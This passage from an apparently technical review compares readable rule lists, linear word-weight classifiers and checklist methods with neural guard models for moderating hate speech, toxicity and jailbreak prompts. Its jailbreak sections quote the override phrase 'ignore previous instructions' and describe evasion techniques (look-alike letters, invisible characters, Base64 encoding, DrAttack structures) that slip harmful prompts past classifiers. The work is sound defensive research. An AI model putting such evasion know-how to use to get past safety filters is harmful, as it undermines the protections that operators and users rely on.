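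The rules take little computation to run. FLAME takes 4.3 milliseconds per message on average and uses a tenth of a processor core. mySociety's 1,500 expressions sorted 13,000 motions in two minutes, and in four seconds after a language model translated the program into a faster programming language. At RuleChef's speed, a million passages would take ten minutes, while the directly prompted language model would need about 17 days if it handled them one at a time.

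CLIPPER averaged 9.6 rules on tabular datasets with 2,000 examples, but one variant produced anywhere from 1 to 74. The number of rules is only a rough guide to how much work they take to read, because a single rule can be long. When Kumar and colleagues had CLIPPER write programs to extract values such as a patient's weight from medical notes, the typical program for a single value had six rules and about 80 lines of code.

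These figures exclude labelled examples, which are probably the largest expense. CLIPPER's error on all three review datasets was still falling at 750 examples. A team using CLIPPER would also need new labels whenever the policy changed, whereas a guard model like gpt-oss-safeguard can start from a written policy alone.

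## Accuracy of rules and linear models against guard models on moderation benchmarks

There is no direct test of rules written by language models on harmful content. The closest evidence comes from classifiers that use word lists or weighted words, which a language model could also write. Several studies compared these with neural models trained on the same data.

### Word lists for hate speech

*Rule By Example* (Clarke, Hall and colleagues, 2023) tested a set of 2,957 rules, each of which flagged any text containing a particular slur, hateful verb or short phrase, on three datasets. In HateXplain, both hateful and offensive posts counted as violations. In Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments, only identity hate counted. In the Contextual Abuse Dataset (CAD), a set of Reddit posts, only abuse aimed at an identity counted. For HateXplain and CAD, the paper also generated separate rule sets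 from the words that annotators had marked as their reasons for a label.

| F1 | HateXplain | Jigsaw | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| General word list | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Rules from annotators' reasons | 0.75 | – | 0.19 |
| MPNet, a neural text model | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Rule By Example, built on MPNet | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The rules score nearly as well as the neural models on HateXplain because most of the test posts are violations. The share is about 59%, so a program that flagged every post would have an F1 of about 0.75. The rules made from annotators' reasons flagged nearly every post, including 98% of the violations and roughly nine in ten harmless posts.

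On Jigsaw, where about 1% of comments are violations, the general word list found 36% of the violations, and five out of six of its flags were wrong. On CAD, it found 19% of the violations, but 59% of its flags were right, a higher precision than any of the neural models achieved. A word list can therefore be useful to a service that wants few false alarms and has another way to catch the violations the list misses.

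To improve on the lists, Clarke and colleagues gave each rule an example text and trained two neural networks of 110 million parameters each. One network turns the post into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for the examples from the rules the post matches. If no rule matches, the program picks examples at random. Training moves the two vectors closer for hateful posts and further apart for harmless ones. If *D* is the distance between them, a hateful post adds ½*D*² to the training error, and a harmless one adds ½ max(*m* − *D*, 0)², which is zero once the vectors are at least *m* apart. The classifier flags a post if the post's vector is close enough to the vector of the examples.

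With each flag, the system can show the rules that matched and the most similar examples. But it is not a transparent classifier, because the rules do not make the decision. Two posts that match the same rule can get opposite verdicts because of differences computed by the networks' 220 million parameters. As with ordinary rules, moderators can still add a new rule with an example and use it without retraining the networks.

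### How a linear classifier weighs words

A word list treats all its entries alike, whereas a linear classifier gives each word its own weight. A training algorithm sets these weights to best separate violating posts from harmless ones. The classifier usually multiplies each weight by the word's TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) value, which is high for words that are common in the post but rare in others. If a word occurs *t* times in a post, and *n* of the *N* training posts contain it, a simple version of the value is *t* × ln(*N*/*n*).

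The following invented classifier learned four words from 1,000 posts.

| Word | Posts containing it | ln(1000/*n*) | Weight | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill | 20 | 3.91 | 0.5 | +1.96 |
| tonight | 50 | 3.00 | 0.1 | +0.30 |
| you | 500 | 0.69 | 0.2 | +0.14 |
| game | 40 | 3.22 | −0.6 | −1.93 |

The classifier adds up these effects, subtracts 2 and flags the post if the result is above zero, so anyone can check its decisions by hand. It flags "I'll kill you tonight", which scores about 0.4, but not "I'll kill you in the game tonight", which scores about −1.5.

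"I'll murder you tonight" scores about −1.6, because "murder" was not in the training posts and adds nothing to the score. Many classifiers convert a score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*s*), which here gives a 17% chance of a violation, slightly less than for the joke about the game. The classifier does not detect unknown words, so it can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

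### Linear models and neural models on jailbreaks

The most detailed comparison of word-based classifiers with neural ones is *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which concerns jailbreaks, prompts written to make a chatbot break its own rules. The paper combines nine public collections into 43,523 distinct prompts, 55% of them malicious.

The researchers trained five classifiers that run on ordinary processors. Three were support vector machines (SVMs), which are linear classifiers, and used TF-IDF values for about 15,000 words and word pairs, about 5,000 sequences of three to five characters, or both. The other two, LightGBM and Random Forest, combine many decision trees. All five also used eight simple measurements, such as the prompt's length and share of capital letters. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) three neural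 models: Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, the smaller DeBERTa-v3, and Mamba with 130 million parameters.

The first test used a random split of all nine collections. In the second, the team trained on four collections and tested on the other five. In the third, a program disguised the prompts by replacing some letters with look-alikes such as 3 for *e*, misspelling about 15% of the words, and inserting invisible characters.

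| Classifier | F1, same sources | Recall, new sources | F1, disguised text | Milliseconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, words | 0.964 | 27.0% | 0.910 | 3.4 |
| SVM, characters | 0.959 | 24.1% | 0.933 | 4.6 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 26.0% | 0.948 | 49.4 |
| Random Forest | 0.960 | 6.0% | 0.939 | 67.2 |
| Mamba | 0.960 | 97.5% | 0.927 | 24.3 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 47.9% | 0.684 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.974 | 66.5% | 0.687 | 48.5 |

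On the same sources, the classifiers differ little in accuracy but greatly in cost. Majhi and colleagues estimate that classifying a million prompts would cost $0.17 with the word-based SVM, $2.77 with LightGBM and $13.54 with Gemma-2. LightGBM took as long as Gemma-2 but ran on a cheaper machine.

On new sources, the word-based classifiers missed about three quarters or more of the attacks, making the same mistake as the invented classifier with "murder". Majhi and colleagues tested a pipeline that applies regular expressions first, then LightGBM, and uses Mamba only for the prompts that LightGBM is unsure about. LightGBM confidently classified 72% of the attacks as harmless, so Mamba never judged them, and the pipeline raised F1 on this test only from 0.435 to 0.573.

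This test is harder than one that only changes the wording of prompts, because the four training collections contain many elaborate jailbreak templates, while the other five consist largely of plain requests for harmful help. Learning to recognise "ignore previous instructions" teaches a classifier little about requests for bomb-making advice. F1 is a poor measure here because 97% of the test prompts are malicious, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.985.

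Mamba's recall of 97.5% may not come from a fair test. Majhi and colleagues used one trained version of Mamba throughout, and its training data probably included prompts from all nine collections. An appendix suggests how much this could matter, since a LightGBM classifier apparently trained on the mixed data scored 0.991 on the "new" sources, compared with 0.412 in the main results. Mamba also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. DeBERTa-v3 and Gemma-2 provide better evidence for neural models, because they recognised more of the new attacks than any word-based classifier did, though they still missed a third to a half.

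### The conflicting results on disguised text

In the main results on disguised text, the order appears reversed, with LightGBM 26 points ahead of Gemma-2. Word-based methods may plausibly do well because a disguised "terr0rist" still contains the sequences "terr" and "rist", which a character-based classifier can recognise. A neural model splits text into tokens, and a single changed letter can produce tokens that rarely appeared together in its training data.

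However, two appendices to the same study report an F1 of about 0.35 for LightGBM on the disguised prompts, not 0.948. Majhi and colleagues describe training on clean text and testing on disguised text, but they also list a disguised training set and a separate decision threshold for disguised prompts. The classifiers with high scores were therefore probably trained on disguised examples, unlike those with low scores. Mamba's training also included disguised examples, while Gemma-2 and DeBERTa-v3 seem to have been trained only on clean text.

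If this explanation is right, the 26-point lead reflects a difference in training data, and disguises absent from training hurt word-based classifiers at least as much as neural ones. A platform could still use the result, because it can easily generate disguised copies of its training posts, and a linear model trained on them seems to handle the same disguises later.

### How many words a classifier needs

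The classifiers in these tests need little compute but are far too large to be transparent. The word-based SVM has about 15,000 weights, and the random forest combines the votes of 300 trees.

Majhi and colleagues also ran a small experiment to judge how difficult each dataset was, and it is the closest available test of a sparse linear model. They ranked words and word pairs by how strongly each was associated with the label, then trained a linear classifier on only the top ones. The experiment included two datasets of social harms, one of hate speech and one of toxic comments.

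| F1 | Jailbreaks, same sources | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 terms | 0.784 | 0.675 | 0.386 |
| 100 terms | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.508 |
| 500 terms | 0.935 | 0.746 | 0.517 |
| Up to 20,000 terms | 0.962 | 0.820 | 0.510 |
| Gemma-2, fine-tuned | 0.974 | 0.915 | 0.600 |
| Flagging everything | 0.697 | 0.660 | 0.150 |

With patience, a person could study a list of 100 terms, and for jailbreaks such a list achieves most of the performance of the larger classifiers. For hate speech, it is only 6 points better than flagging everything and 19 points behind Gemma-2. People who write jailbreaks copy one another's templates, so the likely reason for the difference is the same as for spam and film reviews.

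On new sources, the F1 for jailbreaks rose from 0.347 with 100 terms to 0.392 with 500, then fell to 0.276 with 5,000. The extra terms probably described the training collections rather than attacks in general. A short list may therefore lose less accuracy than a long one when the content changes, although all these scores are too low for practical use.

A statistical ranking picked the terms, and a language model might pick better ones. CLIPPER's results suggest that having a language model pick them helps most when labelled examples are scarce. The ranking used thousands of examples, so choosing better single words would probably bring only a modest gain. Patterns longer than a word or two might add more.

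On toxicity, the full SVM and Gemma-2 had almost the same F1, but the SVM missed more toxic comments and Gemma-2 wrongly flagged more harmless ones. The SVM, trained on 1.5 million comments, had a precision of 77% and a recall of 50%. Gemma-2 had a precision of 44% and a recall of 93%. About 8% of the comments are toxic, so in every 1,000 comments, the SVM would catch about 40 of the 80 toxic ones and wrongly flag about 12 others. Gemma-2 would catch about 74 and wrongly flag about 95.

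| | Toxic comments caught | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, F1 0.603 | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| Gemma-2, F1 0.600 | 74 | 6 | 93 |

A service that removes comments automatically might prefer the SVM, and one that sends flagged comments to reviewers might prefer Gemma-2. But operators can adjust either classifier's threshold, and F1 at a single threshold does not show which would then be better. LightGBM's reported 0.674 on this task is not comparable with either figure, because Majhi and colleagues calculated it differently.

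### Weights supplied by a language model

The weakness with unknown words can be partly fixed while keeping the final classifier readable. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022) introduced Aug-imodels, a family of methods that use a language model while building the classifier but don't need it afterwards.

In the linear version, Aug-GAM, the language model turns each word or short phrase into a vector **v**. Training finds a single vector **w**, and the weight of a phrase is the product **w**·**v**. Phrases with similar meanings have similar vectors, so they get similar weights. The program can calculate the weights in advance and store them in a table, so classifying a text only requires adding up the stored weights of its phrases, as in the example with "kill" and "game".

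Because the weight depends on the vector, the method can also assign a weight to a phrase that never occurred in training. An ordinary linear classifier would give it zero. In one test, the researchers trained Aug-GAM on two-word phrases from film reviews and used it to calculate weights for three-word phrases. These weights agreed with people's ratings of how positive or negative the same phrases were.

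In moderation, "murder you" could get a high weight because its vector is close to that of "kill you". The operator would have to add the phrase to the table beforehand or call the language model when the phrase first appears. The table is transparent only if it is short. Even then, a reader can see that "murder you" has a high weight but not why the language model placed it near "kill you".

The film-review result does not show that the method works for harmful content, because sentiment mostly adds up from the individual words, while the harm in a post often depends on who is speaking and about whom. Balek et al. came closer by using language-model features to classify hate speech, but their classifier has to run the model on every text. The published results on toxicity and hate speech therefore do not show how much a fixed table of model-supplied weights would improve on ordinary TF-IDF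 weights.

### Small models that are not readable

Some recent guardrails are small and use familiar statistical methods but are not transparent. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) detects harmful prompts with seven kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, a standard linear model that here has only 384 weights. Each weight applies to one coordinate of an embedding, a vector that a neural network with 33 million parameters computes from the whole prompt. If coordinate 212 had a weight of 0.8, for instance, a moderator could not tell what property of the prompt the weight applied to, because the coordinate does not stand for a word or any other nameable property.

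This loss of readability can bring higher accuracy. The system's logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.942 and a recall of 94.7%, and its best classifier reached 0.955 and 95.9%. The harmful test prompts, some of them in Bengali, came from collections that the classifiers were not trained on. But the harmless prompts in both training and testing came from one other collection, so the classifiers may have learned partly to recognise that collection's style.

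Logistic regression took about 38 milliseconds per prompt, including 35 to compute the embedding. Ahmed and colleagues compare this with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, which they report has a recall of 95.2%. They describe experiments only on their own seven classifiers, so the recall figures for Llama Guard 2 and logistic regression may come from different test sets.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested the classifier on harmful prompts disguised in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The classifier found only 7% of these prompts, but it found all 100 after a few readable lines of ordinary code had detected and decoded the strings.

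The classifier missed all 60 prompts from DrAttack, a method that hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking structure. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 let it catch all 60. Ahmed and colleagues report that this caused no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts, none of which scored above 0.027. That is hard to reconcile with the classifier's 95.2% precision at the original threshold, which means some harmless prompts scored above 0.25.

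*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LEG, a neural network with two outputs. One labels the whole prompt as safe or unsafe, and the other marks the words that support the label. The largest version has 304 million parameters.

Few datasets mark such words, so the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, why people consider each training prompt safe and why they consider it unsafe. One of these questions always has a false premise. The researchers kept only the words that the model chose in both answers, and only when it accepted the true premise and rejected the false one.

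Highlighting did not make the verdicts worse. When trained and tested on the Aegis 2.0 dataset, the largest LEG had an F1 of 87.5%, compared with 87.4% for the same network without highlighting. Its highlights matched the GPT-4o-mini labels with an F1 of 79.6% on that dataset, but the F1 was between 38% and 77% when the training and test data came from different sources.

Islam and Surdeanu tested whether LEG's verdicts depend on the words it highlights. They hid the one, two or three words it had marked most confidently and measured the F1 of its verdicts again.

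| Training and test data | Nothing hidden | 1 word hidden | 2 words hidden | 3 words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 50.3 | 37.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 77.7 |

The researchers conclude that the explanations are faithful, meaning they reflect the real basis of the verdicts, and the Aegis result supports this. On WildGuardMix, however, LEG still reached most of its correct verdicts when the three words it gave as its main reasons were hidden, so a moderator who saw only those words would have an incomplete account. The experiment also did not test hiding three random words, which would show how much of the drop in performance comes from removing any words at all.

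Highlights also leave out the rule behind a decision. "Kill" may be highlighted in a question about killing a person but not in one about killing a computer process, and a reader can't see from the highlights what made the difference. In a linear classifier, the reader can find the weight that made the difference.

### What current guard models score

None of these studies tested a short list of rules on the benchmarks that developers use for guard models, but guard models' scores there show what such a list would have to match. Zaratiana and colleagues compared their small model GLiGuard with six larger ones on nine test sets, five of user prompts and four of chatbot responses. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for six of the seven models.

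| Model | Parameters | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average, prompts | Average, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 73.5 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 82.5 | 70.8 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 81.0 | 86.8 | 81.6 | 84.6 | 75.9 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 69.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 72.1 | 80.7 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 68.8 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 84.1 |
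| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 74.1 | 86.3 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 69.3 |

Llama Guard 4 trails on most of these sets, so a transparent classifier that matched it would still be well behind the better guard models. However, it scored 97% to 98% on two sets of blatantly harmful prompts, which raise its average, and 88.9% on responses to the deliberately confusing questions in XSTest, where GLiGuard scored 74.3%. GLiGuard's team lists sensitivity to harmless trigger words, the typical fault of a keyword filter, among the model's remaining problems.

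The ranking also depends on training data. WildGuard and GLiGuard were both trained on the training split of the dataset that WildGuardTest comes from, so their scores on that benchmark are in-domain. On the OpenAI Moderation set, Llama Guard 4 scores higher than WildGuard, GLiGuard and Qwen3Guard.

LEG was also tested on two of these benchmarks. After training on Aegis 2.0, the largest LEG scored 87.5% on Aegis 2.0 and 79.0% on the WildGuard test data, ahead of Llama Guard 4 on both. Islam and Surdeanu calculated F1 for unsafe prompts only, whereas Zaratiana and colleagues describe theirs as an average over both labels. This may make little difference, since the WildGuard model scores 88.9% on the WildGuard data in both studies, and 81.9% and 80.7% on Aegis 2.0.

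The jailbreak results are not comparable with those in this table, so the SVM's F1 of 0.964 does not show that it beats Llama Guard 4. The SVM learned from the same collections as its test prompts, and its test set was balanced and full of recurring templates. The hate speech scores are a better guide to the size of the gap, because every classifier there trained and tested on the same data. The best SVM scored 0.838, LightGBM 0.872, DeBERTa-v3 0.889 and Gemma-2 0.915. A classifier with 100 readable terms scored 0.723, which is considerably further behind than a large word-based one.

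Majhi and colleagues compared their word-based classifiers with the smallest Llama Guard 3, which has 1 billion parameters, but the comparison was not a fair one. Llama Guard had an F1 of zero on all three jailbreak tests. They explain that its 14 harm categories do not cover attempts to manipulate a chatbot, so it correctly labels such prompts safe. That may explain the results on the first and third tests, but it does not explain the second well, because that test has many plain requests for harmful help. The same model also scored 49.6% on Aegis 2.0 in the figures that Islam and Surdeanu cite. A fault in the set-up is a possible explanation, and the zero scores should not count as evidence that word weights can beat Llama Guard.

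### Naming the rule that a post breaks

All the scores so far measure a yes-or-no decision, but a moderator who removes a post often has to name the rule it broke. Mazzoni and Failla tested this harder task on two benchmarks. PluRule consists of pairs of Reddit comments from the same discussion, one that breaks a rule of its community and one that follows it. HateModerate consists of sentences that people matched to 41 items in Facebook's hate speech policy.

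The researchers tested two System One Models, Jev and Laya. Like guard models, System One Models read instructions in ordinary language, but they return a choice from a list or a probability instead of writing text. The researchers gave each model all the written rules in one condition, and in another they added precedents, the five most similar earlier cases with their decisions. The table shows the results on HateModerate.

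| Model and information | Violations flagged | Violations flagged under the right item |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, rules only | 98.2% | 27.6% |
| Jev, rules and precedents | 96.5% | 54.3% |
| Laya, rules only | 100.0% | 10.4% |
| Laya, rules and precedents | 99.7% | 25.4% |

Laya's recall looks perfect because it flagged nearly every sentence, including harmless ones, and it rarely chose the right item. Jev did much better, but even with precedents it gave the wrong reason for more than two fifths of the violations it flagged. Mazzoni and Failla had also made the benchmark somewhat easier by removing 175 sentences that violated several items.

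The wording of the policy seems to have contributed less than the precedents did. In a further condition, the researchers gave Jev five precedents but no written rules, and replaced the names of the policy items with arbitrary codes. Jev chose the right outcome in 52.5% of cases, counting both violations and harmless sentences, compared with 50.9% when it saw the real names. It apparently relied mostly on comparing the sentence with the precedents, which is also how a classifier trained on labelled examples gets its rules.

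PluRule was harder still. A program that never found a violation would be right on 50% of the comments, since half of them comply.

| System | Right outcome overall | Broken rule correctly named | Compliant comments passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning setting | 55.0% | 40.9% | 69.2% |
| Jev, rules only | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| Jev, rules and precedents | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
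| Jev, precedents only | 58.3% | 26.5% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, was only 5 points better than doing nothing when it saw just the comment. Adding the discussion and other context raised its best result to 57.7%. Jev got its highest overall score, in the last row, when it could choose only among rules that appeared in the precedents. There it passed most comments and named the broken rule in about a quarter of the violations, so the overall score overstates how useful it was as a moderator.

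Detecting toxicity helps little in many of these communities. The largest ones in PluRule include forums for spreadsheet questions, Pokémon trades and identifying half-remembered things, where a polite comment can easily break a rule. A keyword program may work well for some of these rules, such as those that require a tag or ban a kind of link. Other rules, such as a requirement to engage with someone's argument, have no obvious keywords.

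A rule set has an advantage on this task because its author can attach a policy item to every rule, so each flag comes with a reason. The reason can be wrong if a pattern written for one item matches a violation of another. Mazzoni and Failla did not test a word-based classifier on either benchmark, so the size of this problem is unknown.

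## Checklists and logic programs that call a language model for every item

Word lists and word weights miss harmful texts whose vocabulary does not reveal the harm. xList-Hate, the hate speech checklist described earlier, avoids this problem by having a language model answer its questions. Other systems use adjectives instead of questions, or logic rules and code instead of a decision tree, but all of them call a language model for every item.

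### The ten questions and one decision

Girón and colleagues took their questions from definitions of hate speech used by international organisations and social platforms. In shortened form, they are:

1. Does the text target someone because of a protected characteristic, such as religion or disability?
2. Is it derogatory about that characteristic?
3. Does it use slurs, epithets or negative stereotypes?
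4. Does it dehumanise a group or portray it as a threat?
5. Does it blame a group for social problems, or accuse it of wrongdoing, because of its identity?
6. Does it call for excluding a group or denying it equal rights?
7. Does it threaten a group or wish it harm?
8. Does it call on others to attack a group?
9. Is the writer serious, as opposed to quoting, reporting or joking?
10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked because of their identity?

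Each prompt contains one question, a note on its scope and a few worked examples. One example insults gamers by calling them losers, but the answer to the first question is no because gamers are not a protected group. The model writes a short justification before it answers yes or no.

The researchers let a decision tree set the final rule instead of writing one themselves, such as requiring a yes to the first question, because datasets define hate speech differently. Each endpoint of the tree, called a leaf, must hold at least 1% of the training examples, so a tree can have up to 100 leaves. That is too many to keep in mind, but the path to any one leaf is short.

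One published path concerns a comment that defends the police. The writer calls critics of the police "lunatics" and asks who they would want nearby if armed Muslim conservatives attacked a pride parade. Mistral 24B, a model with 24 billion parameters, gave these answers:

| Question, in the tree's order | Answer | The model's reason, condensed |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs, epithets or stereotypes? | Yes | "Lunatics" is an epithet |
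| Serious, not quoting or joking? | Yes | The writer endorses the hostility |
| Threat or wish of harm? | No | No explicit threat |
| Dehumanising or portraying as a threat? | Yes | It demonises a group |
| Blame because of identity? | Yes | It accuses a group of wrongdoing |
| Call for exclusion? | Yes | It implies removing people |

The tree classified the comment as hateful, although the dataset's annotators had not. The first answer is doubtful because "lunatics" refers to critics of the police, and those critics are not a protected group. The path also skips the question about protected characteristics, which had little influence in any of the fitted trees. Girón and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since a text that dehumanises people must already have a target. But the question about dehumanising language mentions only "some group", so the trees may have learned a broader definition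 of hate speech than the researchers intended. A reader can spot this fault in the tree, whereas finding it in a guard model would take many test cases.

### Accuracy against direct prompting and fine-tuning

Girón and colleagues first compared the checklist with asking the same model directly whether a text is hate speech. On HateXplain, the AUC of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 0.605 with the direct question to 0.802 with the checklist. Six of the eight models improved on all five test sets. The smallest model, Llama 3 1B, got worse on two sets, and Llama 3 8B got slightly worse on one.

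Some of this gain may come from differences in labelled data and scoring rather than from splitting up the question. The tree was trained on labelled posts from other datasets, whereas the direct prompt included no labelled examples. The direct method's score was the probability of "yes" after the model had written a justification. The justification usually settles the answer, so most of these scores are probably close to 0 or 1 and rank the posts only coarsely. The tree's score is the share of training posts in a leaf that are hateful, which can take many values.

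Comparison with fine-tuning is a stricter test because both methods then learn from the same labels. The table gives AUC for Mistral 24B. The out-of-domain figure is the average over the other four test sets.

| Training data | Checklist, in-domain | Fine-tuned, in-domain | Checklist, out-of-domain | Fine-tuned, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.842 | 0.912 | 0.897 | 0.910 |
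| HateXplain | 0.830 | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.658 |
| Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.863 | 0.809 |

The 0.658 is an outlier, probably because something went wrong in that training run. That model scored 0.524 on HateCheck, barely better than chance, while the other seven language models fine-tuned on HateXplain averaged between 0.788 and 0.884 out-of-domain. The checklist did better out-of-domain with four of those seven, by 1 to 3 points.

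Across all eight models and three training sets, the checklist had the higher out-of-domain AUC in 8 of 24 comparisons. None of those 8 were with Measuring Hate Speech, the largest and most varied training set. A platform with plenty of good labels would therefore usually get better rankings from fine-tuning, even on new sources.

Girón and colleagues put more weight on relative AUC, which is the AUC on another dataset divided by the in-domain AUC. The checklist usually scores higher on this measure, partly because its in-domain AUC is lower. Even a broken classifier can score high on it. DeBERTa fine-tuned on HateXplain had an in-domain AUC of 0.149, far worse than chance, and averaged 0.288 on the other datasets, which gave it a relative AUC of 194%.

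The checklist's advantage is clearer against small neural models, which a platform could more easily run on every post. BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, each fine-tuned on Measuring Hate Speech, had an AUC of about 0.87 in-domain but only 0.74 to 0.75 on the other test sets. A checklist answered by Gemma 3 4B had an AUC of 0.830 in-domain and 0.854 on the others. It may have scored higher on the other sets because some of them are easier.

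### Are the disagreements labelling errors?

Girón and colleagues argue that some of the checklist's apparent mistakes are errors in the datasets. They present five comments on which the checklist and a fine-tuned model disagreed. Two of these comments followed the same path through the tree, but annotators had marked one, which insults women, as hateful and the other, which contains a racial slur, as not hateful. The researchers call the second label a clear misannotation.

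They may be right about that comment, but the tree provides little support for it. Only 60% of the training comments in that leaf were hateful, so about four in ten such comments would be expected to have the opposite label. The other leaves had majorities of only 51% to 57%. The annotators may also have read the slur as a word that members of a group use among themselves, an exception included in the checklist's notes on slurs. In another of the five cases, annotators marked an insult as hateful according to the paper's discussion, but not according to its table.

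A more general argument for the claim is sounder. Every leaf holds at least 1% of the training examples, so one wrong label hardly changes its score, whereas a fine-tuned model with billions of parameters can memorise individual mistakes. This protects the tree only against scattered errors; if annotators consistently misjudge a type of comment, the tree will learn their misjudgement. Five selected examples cannot show how many disagreements are labelling errors. To find out, researchers would have to draw a random sample of the disagreements and ask new annotators to judge the comments without seeing either verdict.

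### Adjectives instead of questions

A concept bottleneck model describes an item using named concepts, then classifies it from that description alone. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) built one for hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hate). Its concepts are about 240 adjectives, such as "abusive" and "conciliatory", which the team compiled from earlier research with help from social scientists.

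For each adjective, the program prompts the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to judge whether the adjective describes the text. It then adds up the probabilities that the first token of the answer is any form of "yes". If "Yes" had a probability of 0.52, "yes" 0.11 and "YES" 0.01, the adjective would score 0.64. The score does not require the model to generate text, so it avoids the variation between runs that sampling can cause.

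The final classifier then decides how much each adjective matters for this particular text. If **v** is the list of scores, it computes

**z** = σ(**Wv**) ⊙ **v**,

where **W** is a table of learned numbers, σ turns each result into a value between 0 and 1 with the formula used earlier for probabilities, and ⊙ means multiplying item by item. An adjective with a score of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.8 would enter the next step as 0.72. A small neural network then turns **z** into a probability for each label.

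A moderator can see which adjectives had high values but cannot work out the verdict by hand, although the paper calls this classifier fully transparent. The classifier has about 76,000 parameters, and the relevance of "insulting" depends on the scores of all the other adjectives.

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also tested a simpler and more readable alternative, logistic regression on the same adjective scores, with one weight for each adjective. The table shows macro F1 for German posts labeled offensive or not, for Reddit replies labeled hateful, neutral or counter speech, and on average over all five datasets.

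| Classifier | Offensive posts | Reddit replies | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on conventional text features | 0.586 | 0.413 | 0.514 |
| Logistic regression on adjective scores | 0.777 | 0.577 | 0.670 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.781 | 0.581 | 0.685 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.786 | 0.572 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with a few examples | 0.854 | 0.390 | 0.660 |

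Switching from conventional features to adjectives raised the average for logistic regression by 16 points, while replacing logistic regression with the neural classifier added less than 2. So almost all of the benefit came from having a language model read the text, and a linear final step would have done nearly as well. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that, for toxicity, the hard part was recognising the signals.

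The other three datasets concern trolling and counter speech, so their results are less relevant to removing harmful posts. The paper reports that the concept bottleneck model beats the best published results on four of the five datasets. The paper's own fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large outperformed the bottleneck model on three.

A language model could also supply the concepts. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues had GPT-4o propose 321 different adjectives over four rounds. Fewer than a quarter of the experts' adjectives were among them, even counting synonyms. Replacing the experts' list with GPT-4o's lowered macro F1 from 0.781 to 0.778 on the offensive posts and from 0.739 to 0.720 on a set of YouTube comments. In a separate test, random selections of about 100 of the experts' adjectives did about as well as the whole list, so the exact choice of adjectives seems to matter little.

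That makes the adjectives less convincing as explanations. Fifteen colleagues of the researchers rated the five most important adjectives for a set of counter speech examples. They judged 42% of the adjectives relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. For replies phrased as questions, they judged only 25% relevant. These ratings measure whether an adjective suits the text, not whether removing it would change the verdict. In one published example, the adjectives for a mild remark about a Chicago train line include "worried" and "impious".

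### Predicates with probabilities

A decision tree treats every answer as certain, even if the model was almost undecided. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that keeps the uncertainty. It checks a chatbot's draft replies with ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities and logic rules derive conclusions from them.

For each predicate, a language model receives the user's request, the draft and a description of the predicate, and has to answer "True" or "False". The program scores the predicate by dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.52 and "False" 0.08, the score is 0.52/0.60, or 0.867.

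One rule for detecting needless refusals looks like this, with the names shortened:

```
over_refusal :- benign_context, response_refuses.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". In a published case, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the draft answer was a refusal. The refusal predicate had a probability of 0.867, and the benign-context predicate had a probability of 0.621. ProbLog multiplies them, which gives about 0.54. This is above the 0.5 threshold, so PL-Guard recommended a helpful answer, and the chatbot's model wrote a new one.

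Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two predicates are independent, and they probably are not, because a model is more likely to refuse when the context looks harmful. Without that assumption, the probability that both are true could be between 0.867 + 0.621 − 1 = 0.488 and 0.621, a range that includes the threshold. Multiplying also makes the rule stricter than it looks. Two predicates at 0.7 give only 0.49, so the rule has no effect even though each predicate is more likely true than false.

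Having many rules has the opposite effect and can make the combined probability too high. The main policy has eight rules for harmful answers. If they shared no predicates and each had a probability of 0.2, the chance that at least one applied would be 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. PL-Guard therefore acts on the single most probable rule instead of the combined probability. It checks the rules on harmful answers first, so a suspected harm takes priority over a suspected needless refusal.

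### What PL-Guard achieved on XSTest

Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on the 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, wrote all the answers, served as the judge, and provided the predicate probabilities. A separate model, Qwen3.5, assessed the final answers.

| Method | Unsafe prompts given harmful help | Safe prompts refused or limited | Seconds per prompt |
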